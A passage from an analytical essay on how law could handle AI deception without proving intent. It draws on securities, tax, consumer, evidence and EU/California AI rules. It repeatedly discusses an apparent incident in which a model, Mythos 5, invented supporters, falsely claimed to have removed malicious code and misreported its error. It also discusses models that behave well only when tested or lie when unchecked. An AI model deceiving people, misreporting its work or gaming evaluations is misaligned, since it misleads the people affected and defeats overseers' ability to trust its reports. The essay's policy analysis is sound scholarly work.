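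A model that covers up its failures needs fixing whether it does so from habit or strategy, but the remedy may differ. Smith and colleagues note that developers can measure a habit such as flattery and train it away with ordinary methods, whereas a model that deceives strategically might try to subvert those methods. A developer that mistakes a habit for a strategy may waste months looking for a hidden goal. If it mistakes a strategy for a habit, it may retrain the model, stop seeing cover-ups and release a model that has only become better at hiding them. The sample rule therefore leads to an investigation and does not assume a particular remedy.

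Mythos 5 varied its responses to fit the situation, inventing supporters when it needed approval and rewriting its posts when someone questioned them. Such variation would be strong evidence of strategy in an animal, but it is weaker evidence in a language model, which can fit its wording to almost any situation even when the underlying tendency is a habit. A more direct test would be to rerun the episode with a maintainer who has already said he knows the supporters are fake. If the model kept inventing them, habit would be the more likely explanation. AISI's edits changed the information Mythos 5 had about the maintainer but not what the maintainer believed, so they do not settle whether the behaviour was strategy or habit.

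## The view that intent should be dropped

If the law no longer required proof of intent, it would not matter whether Mythos 5 acted from habit or strategy. On this view, a legislature defines the conduct or result it wants to prevent and holds whoever is responsible liable, whatever they or their software intended. American law has done this more than once after motive turned out to be too hard to prove.

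### Six months of trading

In one case that came to light before the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, two brothers controlled a company and knew it was about to skip its dividend. They sold their shares for about $16 million, waited for the news to come out, and bought a similar number back for about $7 million. Section 16(b) of the Act addresses such trading by letting a company claim the profit when a director, an officer or anyone who owns more than 10% of the company buys and sells its shares within six months, in either order. Thomas Corcoran, who spoke for the drafters, told senators that it would be "absolutely impossible" to prove that a director had planned a quick sale when he bought. He said they needed a "crude rule of thumb". Section 16(b) applies whether or not the insider was aware of inside information, which Rule 10b5-1 requires.

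The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected an early challenge to the section in *Smolowe v. Delendo Corporation* (1943). Seskis and Kaplan, the president and vice-president of a distilling company, had traded its shares while it was settling a tax claim that had blocked an earlier sale of the business. The company settled the claim for $65,000 and then sold the business for $4 million. Both sides accepted that the two men had acted in good faith and had not made unfair use of what they knew. Seskis had bought 15,504 shares for $25,150.20 and sold slightly more than that number at $2.25 each. He still owed the company his $9,733.80 profit on the 15,504 shares, and Kaplan owed $9,161.05.

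Kaplan had made many trades at different prices, so the judges had to decide which purchases to match with which sales. They chose the method that produces the largest profit, pairing the lowest purchase price with the highest sale price. An invented example shows how severe this can be. Suppose an executive makes four trades of 1,000 shares each:

| Month | Trade | Price per share | Cash in or out |
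|---|---|---|---|
| January | Buys | $30 | −$30,000 |
| February | Sells | $20 | +$20,000 |
| March | Buys | $15 | −$15,000 |
| April | Sells | $18 | +$18,000 |

She has lost $7,000 overall. A court would still pair the March purchase with the February sale and find a profit of $5 a share. It would ignore the loss on the other pair, a purchase at $30 and a sale at $18, because the statute lets the company recover "any profit". She would therefore owe the company $5,000.

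The judges accepted that the section would catch honest traders. They reasoned, much as Holmes had in *Ferry v. Ramsey*, that Congress could have banned short-term trading by insiders altogether, so nobody could complain of a milder measure. The measure is also mild because an insider gives up a profit without being found dishonest.

A fixed rule is easy to apply but also easy to plan around. Emerson Electric bought 13.2% of Dodge at $63 a share in a failed takeover attempt. On its lawyer's advice, it first sold enough shares, at $68, to reduce its holding to 9.96%. Two weeks later it sold the rest at $69. In *Reliance Electric Co. v. Emerson Electric Co.* (1972), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court held that Emerson owed only the profit on the first sale, about $185,000 of a total that the dissent put at more than $900,000. Emerson had plainly split the sale to avoid the rule, but a court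 that applies the rule regardless of a trader's good intentions must also disregard bad ones. The majority added that if judges looked for such plans, investors would stop leaving evidence of them.

Judges have not excluded purpose entirely. In *Kern County Land Company v. Occidental Petroleum Corporation*, another case about a failed takeover, the Supreme Court spared a shareholder partly because the transaction gave it no opportunity to speculate on inside information. Critics want to go further, and Business Law Today's *Repeal or Amend Section 16(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934* argues for changing or abolishing the section. The section is also unusual because the Securities and Exchange Commission cannot sue under it, which leaves enforcement to companies and their shareholders. The two shareholders who sued Seskis and Kaplan stood to gain about $3 between them, and their lawyers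 received $3,000.

### Gifts shortly before death

Congress has tried nearly every method in turn with the American estate tax. The tax applies to property people leave at death, so a dying millionaire could avoid it by giving everything away first. From 1916 Congress therefore also taxed gifts made "in contemplation of death", which made the tax depend on the motive of a giver who had since died. The law included a rebuttable presumption for gifts made within two years of death, but it did not help the government much. Justice Harlan Stone later counted 102 cases that had depended on the giver's motive. The government won 20 outright and lost 78. The cases it won involved gifts of about $4 million, and those it lost involved more than $120 million. In one of the lost cases, the donor was 71 and gave away $46 million within two months of dying. In another, a donor over eighty had consulted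 a tax expert before giving away nearly $37 million.

In 1926 Congress made the presumption conclusive. The following year John Donnan put securities in trust for his four children, and he died within two years. The trial court found that he had not made the gifts in contemplation of death, but the statute made that finding irrelevant. The U.S. Supreme Court held the presumption unconstitutional in *Heiner v. Donnan* (1932). Justice George Sutherland, who had dissented in *Ferry v. Ramsey*, wrote that it would treat a healthy young man killed by lightning as if the thought of death had prompted his gift. The government argued, as many lawyers do, that a conclusive presumption is really a rule of substantive law. Sutherland replied that Congress could not legislate a fact into existence, whatever the presumption was called.

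Stone's count of the cases comes from his dissent. He saw no difference between conclusively presuming that every gift made within two years of death had the forbidden motive and simply taxing all such gifts. Congress had the power to tax gifts, and these gifts reduced estate tax revenue the most.

Congress eventually did what Stone had described. Until 1976, an estate could escape the tax by showing that the gift had served some purpose in the giver's lifetime, and many estates went to court to try. The Tax Reform Act of that year replaced the presumption with what *Hutchinson v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue*, a federal appeals decision, calls a mandatory rule. The tax would cover gifts made within three years of death, whatever the reason. In the spring of 1978, Richard Ekins, who was 51, transferred five life insurance policies to his wife. The policies were worth $2,241 for gift tax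 purposes. He died of a heart attack about five weeks after the last transfer, and they were then worth $484,611. His estate relied on *Heiner*, but the Seventh Circuit rejected the argument in *Estate of Richard S. Ekins v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (1986), because the new rule did not presume anything about Ekins's motive and Congress could reasonably want to end disputes about motive. The judges also doubted that much of *Heiner* was still good law.

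The young man struck by lightning would have paid the same tax under the 1976 rule as under the 1926 one, but the later rule was more honest because it did not require anyone to say that he had been thinking about death. A legislature that wants developers to pay for a model's false statements can likewise either presume conclusively that the model meant to deceive or require developers to pay for certain kinds of false statements regardless of intent. The second rule is easier to defend, and nobody will mistake it for a finding that the model meant to deceive.

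Congress has since narrowed the rule. The current text, in OpenJurist's *26 U.S.C. § 2035*, mainly covers life insurance and property in which the giver had kept some benefit or control. A rule that doesn't require intent catches fewer innocent people if it covers only the transactions people most often use for avoidance.

### Misled customers and a polluted creek

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, applies a similar approach to deception itself. Its *Enforcement Policy Statement on Deceptively Formatted Advertisements* summarises a test that dates from 1983. A statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their decisions. When a claim is aimed at a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. An advertisement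 for children's toys, for example, has to be clear to children.

If the man selling the crashed car were a dealer, he would fail this test in all five versions of the story, because buyers would reasonably believe him and a crash matters to anyone choosing a car. He would fail even in the version where he checked the service history and an earlier owner had forged it. In that case, an order to stop making the claim would still be fair, but a fine would seem harsh.

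Canadian judges found a way to avoid that harshness. In *R. v. Sault Ste. Marie (City)* (1978), which reached the Supreme Court of Canada, a city had hired a contractor to dispose of its rubbish, and the site polluted nearby water. Prosecutors charged the city with causing or permitting the pollution. Courts would rarely convict anyone of such an offence if prosecutors had to prove intent, but without that requirement they could convict people who had been as careful as anyone could be. The Supreme Court had already held that people could be guilty of possessing undersized lobsters without knowing they had them.

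The judges created a category between the two. Prosecutors need only prove that the accused did the prohibited act. The accused can then avoid conviction by proving, on the balance of probabilities, that they took all reasonable care or reasonably believed in facts that would have made the act innocent. Canadians call this "strict liability" and reserve "absolute liability" for offences with no such defence. Strantz's *Beyond R. v. Sault Ste. Marie* traces how this due diligence defence spread through Canadian courts, legislation and industry.

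A dealer deceived by a forged history could use this defence, but one with unread repair bills in the glove box could not. The accused bears the burden of proof, as under Morgan's theory of presumptions, but has to prove what they did rather than what they wanted, which is much easier to check. A careful company usually has inspection reports, test results and instructions to staff, all written before anything went wrong.

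### Careless falsehoods by machines

*Truthful AI* (2021), by Owain Evans, Owen Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, proposes a standard of this kind, under which AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods". These are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have recognised this. Nobody has to decide whether the system believed the statement or wanted others to believe it. A chatbot that gives the wrong date for a famous battle has been negligent, because the right date is in standard encyclopedias. Repeating an error about an obscure battle would not be negligent if historians had discovered the error only last week. The standard becomes stricter as models improve, since a better model can recognise more of its own mistakes.

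Evans and colleagues suggest that institutions could assess systems before release and rule on particular statements afterwards. They warn that whoever decides what counts as false could use that power for censorship or propaganda. This danger is smaller for statements about battles and airfares than for statements about politics.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held an airline liable for its chatbot's mistake about a fare. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days, but according to another page of the airline's website, he could not claim it after travelling. The airline argued in effect that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this, found that the airline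 had not taken reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate, and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages. The airline was liable because of its own carelessness, so the chatbot's intentions were irrelevant. Under EU product liability law, liability similarly depends on whether a product was defective.

The EU's AI Act drops intent only in part. Article 5 bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or "purposefully" manipulative or deceptive ones, with "the objective, or the effect" of seriously distorting people's behaviour. The distortion must lead someone to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Because "effect" is enough, a regulator need not prove that anyone wanted to distort the person's behaviour, and the Act's preamble adds that nobody need have intended the harm. But unless the techniques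 are subliminal, a company can still argue that they were not purposefully manipulative or deceptive.

Dropping intent still leaves the regulator to prove causation, which can be just as difficult. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, doubts that the Act will prevent harm from long relationships with chatbots. A chatbot might reinforce a user's low mood over months of conversations that each seem insignificant. To prove the effect, a regulator would have to separate the chatbot's influence from that of the illness that brought the user to it. Telling users that they are talking to an AI system may not help either, since Krook cites evidence that this can deepen their trust in it.

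### Lies without motives

AI researchers can also set intent aside and try to detect statements that a model knows are false. A strategic deceiver will often need to make such statements, and they are much easier to elicit in a laboratory than strategic deception. Smith and colleagues also suggest that a researcher could question a model after each task to check whether it believed its own answers.

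This drops the requirement of purpose but keeps that of knowledge, which was the harder question about Mythos 5. Smith and colleagues give several examples of how hard it can be. The model that gives wrong answers to users called Alice may know that the answers are false, or its training may have taught it that the name changes which answer is right. Some models deny having abilities that they plainly show elsewhere, and nobody knows whether they are aware of those abilities. In role-play, if a model plays an honest witness in a courtroom drama, the testimony could be called false, because the model knows there was no crime, but it could equally be called neither true nor false, because it is fiction.

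A score for known falsehoods would also miss people and models that mislead without lying. The car seller might say nothing about the crash and truthfully mention that the car passed its inspection last month. The FTC's test covers omissions for this reason.

Researchers can avoid having to establish what a model believes by scoring only conduct, for instance by counting how often each model attacks an outsider or cheats on a task. A company choosing an agent to do its accounts could use these figures without deciding what the agents believe, because a large difference between two agents would matter to the company whatever the cause.

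### The same score for different reasons

The main objection is that honest error and scheming may look the same in a test but lead to very different behaviour afterwards. Suppose two models each make 40 false statements in a test of 1,000 questions, a rate of 4%. The first misremembers dates, and 40 of the questions are about dates. The second answers falsely whenever it sees that nobody will check, and the testers accidentally left 40 questions unchecked. A company then gives each model work in which 4% of the questions are about dates and people check only half the answers. The first model is still wrong 4% of the time, but the second is now wrong 50%.

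In a milder example from AISI's simulated exercises, Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored 0%, but GPT-5.5's main reason for not attacking was practical. If the practical obstacles were removed, its score would probably rise before Opus 5.5's.

Testers can answer part of the objection by varying the conditions. If they had deliberately checked some answers and not others, they would have caught the second model without asking what it wanted. But they have to think of the right condition to vary, and they would think to vary the checking because the model might be scheming. So in practice, even people who score only conduct need some theory about motives to design a good test.

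A trained model can also satisfy the rule but not its purpose, as Emerson did when it stopped at 9.96%. If training penalises false statements, the model may learn to mislead with true ones. A broad standard like the FTC's is harder to get around in this way than a fixed list of forbidden acts, but also harder to apply, because somebody must judge what would mislead a reasonable person.

Supporters of dropping intent can reply that the law need not drop it everywhere. Conduct alone would be enough for the mildest consequences, such as correcting a false statement, compensating the person it misled or withdrawing a model until it passes a new test. Heavier penalties would require proof of intent. American law already treats corporate insiders this way. An insider who buys and sells his company's stock within six months must give up the profit whatever he was thinking, but the government must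 prove a guilty state of mind to imprison him for fraud.

This is a good reply about penalties. Most people harmed by a false statement want compensation or a correction, and they should not have to wait for a theory of machine belief. The reply is less convincing about prediction. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know what it will do next, so the difference between a bad memory and a hidden plan matters before any harm occurs, and grading the penalties leaves that question until afterwards.

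### Mythos 5 without the question of belief

On this view, Mythos 5 deceived the maintainer by the FTC's standard, applied outside the consumer transactions it was written for. Invented supporters are likely to mislead a reasonable maintainer about how many people want a change, and a false promise that malicious code has been removed is likely to affect whether he approves it. The standard does not depend on whether the model took him for a real person, a persona or neither. The model's claim to have made an "honest mistake" also fits Evans and colleagues' definition of a negligent falsehood, because its own record of its work showed that the claim was untrue.

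The outcome would be different under a rule that depends on harm. The maintainer never approved the code, and AISI has found no damage, so there would be little to compensate except his time. Section 16(b) would not work as a model either, because there was no profit to take away. A rule for AI agents would have to prohibit the attempt itself, as safety laws do when they punish a company for leaving a machine unguarded even if no one has been hurt.

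A due-diligence defence would shift attention from the model to the organisations. AISI could justify the open internet connection and the missing classifiers as necessary for measuring what the models could do. It would be harder to justify not telling the models to leave real people alone, since an explicit ban stopped most of the attacks in the later reruns. That ban appeared late and in an unusual place, so it does not prove that an ordinary instruction would have worked, but writing one would have taken almost no effort. Anthropic could point out that AISI had removed the safeguards, but it would still have to show what it had done to find out how Mythos 5 behaved without them.

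A verdict based only on conduct gives little evidence about whether the problem has gone away. Attacks almost disappeared from AISI's simulated exercises between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, but from that change alone an evaluator cannot tell whether the newer model has improved or has only detected that it was being tested.

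## The view that developers should disclose or be presumed against

Anthropic knows far more than any outside evaluator about how it changed its training between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1. On this view, the law should therefore require developers to disclose what they know. If a developer stayed silent, courts and regulators would assume that the missing evidence was unfavourable, and nobody would have to prove what the developer or its model intended.

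### An adviser's silence

In 1960 an investment newsletter called *A Capital Gains Report* had about 5,000 subscribers. Six times between March and November, its publisher bought shares, recommended them to subscribers as a long-term investment, and sold at a profit when the price rose a few days later, a practice known as scalping. The SEC asked for an order requiring the publisher to tell subscribers about such dealings in future. The lower courts refused because the SEC had not shown that the publisher meant to injure anyone or that any subscriber had lost money.

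The U.S. Supreme Court decided the case as *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Capital Gains Research Bureau, Inc.* (1963). The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 bans any practice that "operates as a fraud or deceit" on clients. The Court held that failing to disclose scalping was such a practice, even if the publisher sincerely believed in the advice. Justice Arthur Goldberg pointed to the SEC study behind the Act, in which a leading adviser had emphasized "subconscious" motives. An adviser who profits from a brief rise in price may not know why he chose a particular share. If the SEC had to prove deliberate dishonesty, it could rarely protect subscribers, whereas disclosure of the adviser's trades lets them judge the advice for themselves.

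The decision has a limited reach. The SEC wanted only disclosure, and Goldberg distinguished the case from criminal prosecutions and from ordinary suits for damages. The Court did not require proof of intent to injure, but Goldberg thought it clear that the publisher had kept quiet on purpose rather than simply forgotten to disclose.

AI developers differ from the publisher in two ways that matter. The publisher had a duty to speak because an adviser is a fiduciary, someone who must put the client's interests first. Developers do not generally have that relationship with their users, so a legislature would have to create the duty. The publisher also knew exactly which shares he had bought, while a developer may not know whether its model deceives people.

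### The missing jewel

Courts have long had a way to deal with people who withhold evidence. In *Armory v Delamirie* (King's Bench, 1722), a chimney sweep found a jewel and took it to a jeweller, who removed it from its socket and refused to return it. Without the stone, nobody could say what it was worth. The Chief Justice told the jurors that unless the jeweller produced it and showed that it was not of the finest quality, they should "presume the strongest against him". They awarded the sweep the value of the best jewel that would fit the socket. They did not have to decide why the jeweller had kept the stone, because the presumption concerned only its value.

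Lawyers now call this an adverse inference, a conclusion drawn against a party because it withheld or destroyed evidence. Scheindlin and Orr describe instructions to draw one as perhaps the most common remedy for lost evidence in American federal courts. Those courts used to disagree about how much fault such an instruction required. Several federal appeals courts thought carelessness could be enough, according to *Rule 37(e)* (2015), an article in the legal journal *Judicature*.

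Since December 2015, a revised Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) has allowed a court to presume that lost electronic information was unfavourable only if the party that lost it "acted with the intent to deprive" its opponent of it. If a careless loss harms the opponent, the judge can order milder measures, such as letting jurors hear about the missing records. In a Maryland case described in FBT Gibbons' *Unintentional Consequences*, the court found "obvious deficiencies" in how a defendant had preserved its records, but refused to presume that the missing records were unfavourable because the plaintiff had not proved intent.

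The rule again requires the injured party to prove what somebody was thinking when the files disappeared, which adverse inferences had made unnecessary. It also treats similar losses differently, because it does not cover physical evidence. In some courts, a party that carelessly scraps a car can still lose its case for doing so, but a developer that carelessly deletes a model's chain of thought would not face an adverse inference.

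The rule also does not require anyone to create evidence, or to keep it before a lawsuit is foreseeable. This matters for internal activations, which a developer may never have saved. A developer can usually recompute them if it has kept the model and the full text of the episode, so a preservation duty for AI should cover at least the model and that text.

### When silence means the worst

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed separately in 1981 that silence can be damaging even without a judge's instruction. Suppose five developers sell AI models to companies that cannot judge the models themselves. The models are worth $100, $80, $60, $40 and $20 to a buyer, and each developer knows its own model's value from testing. Developers can publish their test results or keep quiet, but they cannot fake them, and the buyers know all this.

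If no developer publishes, buyers will pay the average, $60. The two best developers can get more by publishing, so they do, and the average for the rest falls.

| Developers still silent | What buyers pay for a silent developer's model | Who then publishes |
|---|---|---|
| All five | $60 | Those with models worth $100 and $80 |
| $60, $40 and $20 | $40 | The one worth $60 |
| $40 and $20 | $30 | The one worth $40 |
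| $20 | $20 | Nobody else gains by it |

Economists call this unravelling. Nobody has to go through the rounds, because buyers who can follow the reasoning will pay only $20 for a silent developer's model from the start. The Chief Justice's instruction in *Armory* follows the same logic. A jeweller with a poor stone would have produced it to reduce the damages, so a jeweller who produced nothing probably had a good one.

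The argument fails if publishing is expensive. Suppose each developer loses $15 by publishing, either because it must pay for an outside audit or because the results reveal trade secrets. The developer with the $40 model would keep only $25 after publishing, but it can get $30 if it and the developer with the $20 model both stay silent. Unravelling stops there, and buyers pay $30 for the worst model, which is worth only $20.

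It also fails if a developer may have nothing to publish. Suppose there are ten developers, two at each level of quality, and only one in each pair has tested its model. The five untested models are worth $60 on average. If the tested developers at $40 and $20 also stay silent, the seven silent developers' models are worth $360, or about $51 each. The tested developer at $60 still gains by publishing, but the two below it do better by staying silent. A buyer who treated every silent developer as the worst would be unfair to most of them.

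A legal duty to publish solves the first problem, since a developer can no longer decide that disclosure is not worthwhile. The second problem remains, because a developer cannot publish the results of tests it never ran.

### Europe's two directives

The European Union has adopted something like the rule in *Armory* for software. Its *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the Product Liability Directive, covers products that come onto the market from 9 December 2026. The injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but they do not have to prove intent or carelessness.

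Suppose an AI assistant tells a woman that it has made a backup, then deletes her family photographs while tidying her computer. She can show a court the conversation and the empty folder, but she cannot inspect the assistant.

1. **Disclosure.** If her evidence makes the claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as its tests for false reports of finished tasks. The order must be proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. It can also require the developer to present the material in an understandable form.
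2. **Presumed defect.** If the developer does not disclose the evidence, the court must presume that the assistant was defective.
3. **Presumed cause.** Once she has established a defect, the court must presume that it caused the loss if the loss is typical of that kind of defect.
4. **Excessive difficulty.** Even after disclosure, the technology may be too complex for her to prove her case. The court must then presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided she shows that what it presumes is likely.

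The developer may rebut any of these presumptions. Chambers' *Defective by Design*, a commentary for legal practitioners, concludes that "stonewalling" now has serious legal consequences. None of the presumptions depends on whether the assistant lied about the backup or made a mistake.

However, the directive covers only death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data not used for work. The woman can claim because she did not use her lost data for work. Someone who lost money because a chatbot talked them into a bad investment could not claim for it under the directive.

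A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people who sue on the basis of fault. Goicovici (2023) explains in *Rebuttable Presumptions of Causality and Reverberations of Evidence Disclosure* that a court could have presumed that a defendant had broken its duty of care if it disobeyed an order to disclose or preserve evidence. Another presumption would have been that the defendant's fault caused what the AI system did. The proposal came closer than the Product Liability Directive to presuming something about the developer's own conduct, but it would still have presumed carelessness rather than intent.

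The proposal never became law. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it meant to withdraw it, citing "no foreseeable agreement", according to IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration*. Axel Voss, who was leading the European Parliament's work on the proposal, called this a "strategic mistake", Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews. Accounts of the withdrawal give different dates because it took several steps. The Commission approved it on 16 July 2025, according to its notice, *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025), which was published on 6 October.

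### Presuming that the system malfunctioned

Hiller and Sewell (2025), in *Presumptions of AI Malfunction*, propose that American judges adopt a broader presumption without waiting for legislation. It would apply to advanced, opaque AI systems used to make consequential decisions about individuals. A court would presume that the system had malfunctioned, and its developer or vendor could rebut the presumption by explaining how the system reached its decisions.

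Their main example is disparate impact discrimination, where a practice disadvantages a protected group whatever the employer intended. A rejected applicant may suspect that screening software scores older people lower but have no way to examine it. If the employer bought the software, her case is even harder to prove, because the evidence belongs to a company she may not be suing.

Hiller and Sewell defend the presumption on grounds of both probability and fairness, and the fairness argument is better. As with Gervais and Nay's factors for attributing intent, opacity does not make a fault more likely, since a system can be both inscrutable and accurate. But whoever built or sold the system can usually explain it best, and the presumption gives them a reason to do so. They can also avoid the presumption by making the system less opaque.

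Even developers cannot fully explain large language models, so unlike the jeweller, who could have produced the stone, a developer may have no explanation to produce. The presumption would then work almost like strict liability for using such models in important decisions. A legislature might want that result, but it should adopt it openly. A narrower rule would accept evidence that the developer can supply, such as error rates for different groups of applicants.

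### California's reporting duty

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. According to the text archived by AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest requirements apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and must summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. The Act counts a single incident as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion in property.

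All the developers it covers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. There are four kinds of incident. Three of them require actual injury or harm. The fourth is a model's deception of its own developer, and it counts only if:

- the model used deceptive techniques to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring
- this happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour
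- the way it happened demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The developer therefore has to report some deception before anyone is hurt, and nobody has to prove that the developer intended it. The model's aim may still matter, because a developer whose model writes false log entries could argue that this was a trained habit and that the model was not trying "to subvert" anything. A regulator could avoid this argument by requiring a report whenever false entries have defeated monitoring, whatever the cause.

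SB 53 has no presumption like those in the Product Liability Directive. A developer that fails to report an incident has broken the law, but courts don't have to conclude from this that its model is dangerous. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* presents the law as a way to gather evidence for later regulation without halting the technology's development. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) compares it with ten principles of AI governance and finds only partial or vague alignment. Enforcement is another weakness. According to the Center for AI Safety's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, the state will need whistleblowers to learn whether companies are complying.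 Officials cannot presume anything against a developer for an omission they do not know about.

### New York, the EU code and voluntary testing

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) preferred the version of New York's RAISE Act that the state's legislature had passed. That version required reasonable safeguards and barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators on amendments that moved it towards California's disclosure model. The signed Act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

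The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is voluntary. Developers of the most capable models who sign it promise to test them for serious risks, including loss of human control, and to report the results to the EU's AI Office. They can then use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act, while other companies must show this another way. This helps the developers who sign but does not create a presumption against those who don't. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. Because this is a plausible business reason, the refusal is weak evidence that Meta also had something to hide.

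Companies including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also voluntarily committed to internal and external testing. When a developer may have nothing to disclose, outside auditors could help by checking which tests it has run. But an auditor who depends on the developer's fees has a conflict of interest much like the newsletter publisher's, and the public should at least know the terms.

None of these rules presumes that a model or its developer intended to deceive.

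| Rule | What triggers it | What the court or regulator presumes |
|---|---|---|
| *Armory* | Failure to produce the jewel | The jewel was of the best quality |
| Rule 37(e) | Deliberate loss of electronic evidence | The evidence was unfavourable |
| Product Liability Directive | Failure to disclose evidence | The product was defective |
| AI Liability Directive (withdrawn) | Disobeying an order to disclose or preserve evidence | The defendant broke its duty of care |
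| Hiller and Sewell's proposal | An opaque system makes consequential decisions | The system malfunctioned |
| SB 53, the RAISE Act, the EU code and the voluntary testing commitments | No comparable trigger | Nothing about the model or the developer's intent |

### Does a duty to disclose reward not looking?

A company that must disclose its test results may prefer not to test. Suppose the developers in the earlier example, whose models are worth between $20 and $100, have not tested them yet. A test costs $5, and the law requires anyone who tests to publish the result. A developer that doesn't know its model's quality can expect to receive $60 on average if it tests, or $55 after paying for the test. If buyers treat an untested model as average, the developer can get $60 without testing. Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1985 that compulsory disclosure of test results can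 discourage sellers from testing at all.

Several existing rules are weak because they cover only information the developer already has. SB 53's 15-day reporting period begins when the developer discovers an incident, so a developer that monitors its models poorly will have less to report. Under the Product Liability Directive, a defendant must disclose only the evidence at its disposal.

One answer is to presume against developers who haven't tested their models. If buyers or regulators valued an untested model at $50, a developer with no idea of its model's quality would test, because it would expect $55 from testing. But a developer that privately suspected its model was worth $20 would take the $50 and not test, although its model is the one that most needs it. A harsher presumption would reduce what that developer gains by not testing, but would also penalize developers whose untested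 models happened to be good.

The better answer is to require developers to run the test. The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. SB 53 is weaker on this point because it requires large developers to publish and follow their own plans but leaves them considerable freedom over which tests to include.

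The law can also deny people the defence of ignorance. Under the Product Liability Directive, a developer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge. It does not matter what the developer itself chose to find out. Under the related criminal law doctrine of wilful blindness, courts can treat people who deliberately avoid learning a fact as if they knew it.

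SB 53's exception for evaluations is useful because it avoids penalising developers that test carefully for deception. Without it, a developer that built a demanding test might have to report an incident whenever its model failed, while a less careful developer would have nothing to report. But the exception also keeps some of the most informative failures out of the incident reports, although large developers must still summarise the results of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a model.

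Required testing can still become a formality. A developer could choose an easy test, or run a good one on a model that detects it and behaves well only while being tested. Regulators would therefore need some say over the tests, and outside evaluators would need enough access to the model to run their own.

### What Anthropic would have to produce

On this view, the main question about Mythos 5 is whether anyone is withholding evidence. AISI and Anthropic have both published detailed accounts, including findings that embarrass them. Neither has behaved like the jeweller, so there is no basis for a general presumption against them.

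Existing law would probably not have compelled these disclosures. SB 53's deception clause covers a model that deceives its own developer, whereas Mythos 5 deceived the maintainer of an unrelated project. The Product Liability Directive does not apply retroactively to products already on the market, and in any case AISI has found no damage.

The most important gap concerns training. AISI's investigators had too little information to check their suspicion that training had caused Mythos 5's motivated reasoning. A regulator could ask Anthropic for the relevant records, such as the rules for rewarding the model and examples of tasks where it decided that its surroundings were simulated. The regulator could keep them confidential. If Anthropic refused without a good reason, it would be fair to presume that the training had contributed to the behaviour, and to restrict similar models until Anthropic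 showed otherwise.

That presumption would concern how Anthropic trained the model and would not establish that Mythos 5 knew the maintainer was real. Even complete disclosure might not settle that question. In the software-library incident, Anthropic had full access to the model's internal activations, and they gave only weak evidence about what it believed. A court can presume against someone who has a jewel and fails to produce it, but Anthropic may have no further evidence of the model's beliefs to produce.

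## The view that a model is suspect until shown safe

On this view, a company must show that a capable AI model is not dangerously deceptive before releasing it. If the company can't, it must wait or release the model under tighter restrictions. Unlike most presumptions, this one applies even if nothing suspicious has happened, such as a false explanation, a secret transfer or a missing file.

### Permission and blame

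A learner driver who fails her test may not drive alone, because she has not yet shown that she can drive safely. The examiner isn't accusing her of anything, and she can take the test again. A rule about releasing AI models would similarly govern what a developer may do without blaming the developer or the model.

This changes the standard of proof. If a regulator wrongly delays a model, the developer loses money and the public goes without a useful tool for a while, but nobody goes to prison. The regulator can therefore put the burden of persuasion on the developer. The regulator also has to judge how likely a model is to do something in future, whereas a criminal court decides whether somebody did something in the past.

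A regulator deciding about Mythos 5 therefore wouldn't have to settle what the model believed about the maintainer. It would instead ask Anthropic for reasons to expect the next version to leave outsiders alone. Mythos 5.1's good results in AISI's simulated exercises would help only if Anthropic could show that the model hadn't behaved well just because it noticed the test.

### Presuming capability from computing power

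The EU's AI Act contains a presumption that applies without any misconduct. Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's official online text, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities. The law presumes that it has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating point operations (single steps of arithmetic). This threshold is a tenth of the one in California's SB 53.

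The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The developer may argue in the notification that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If it cannot demonstrate this, the Commission must reject the argument. The developer therefore loses when the evidence is evenly balanced, as under Morgan's theory. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative, and the developer must then wait six months and give new reasons to request a reassessment.

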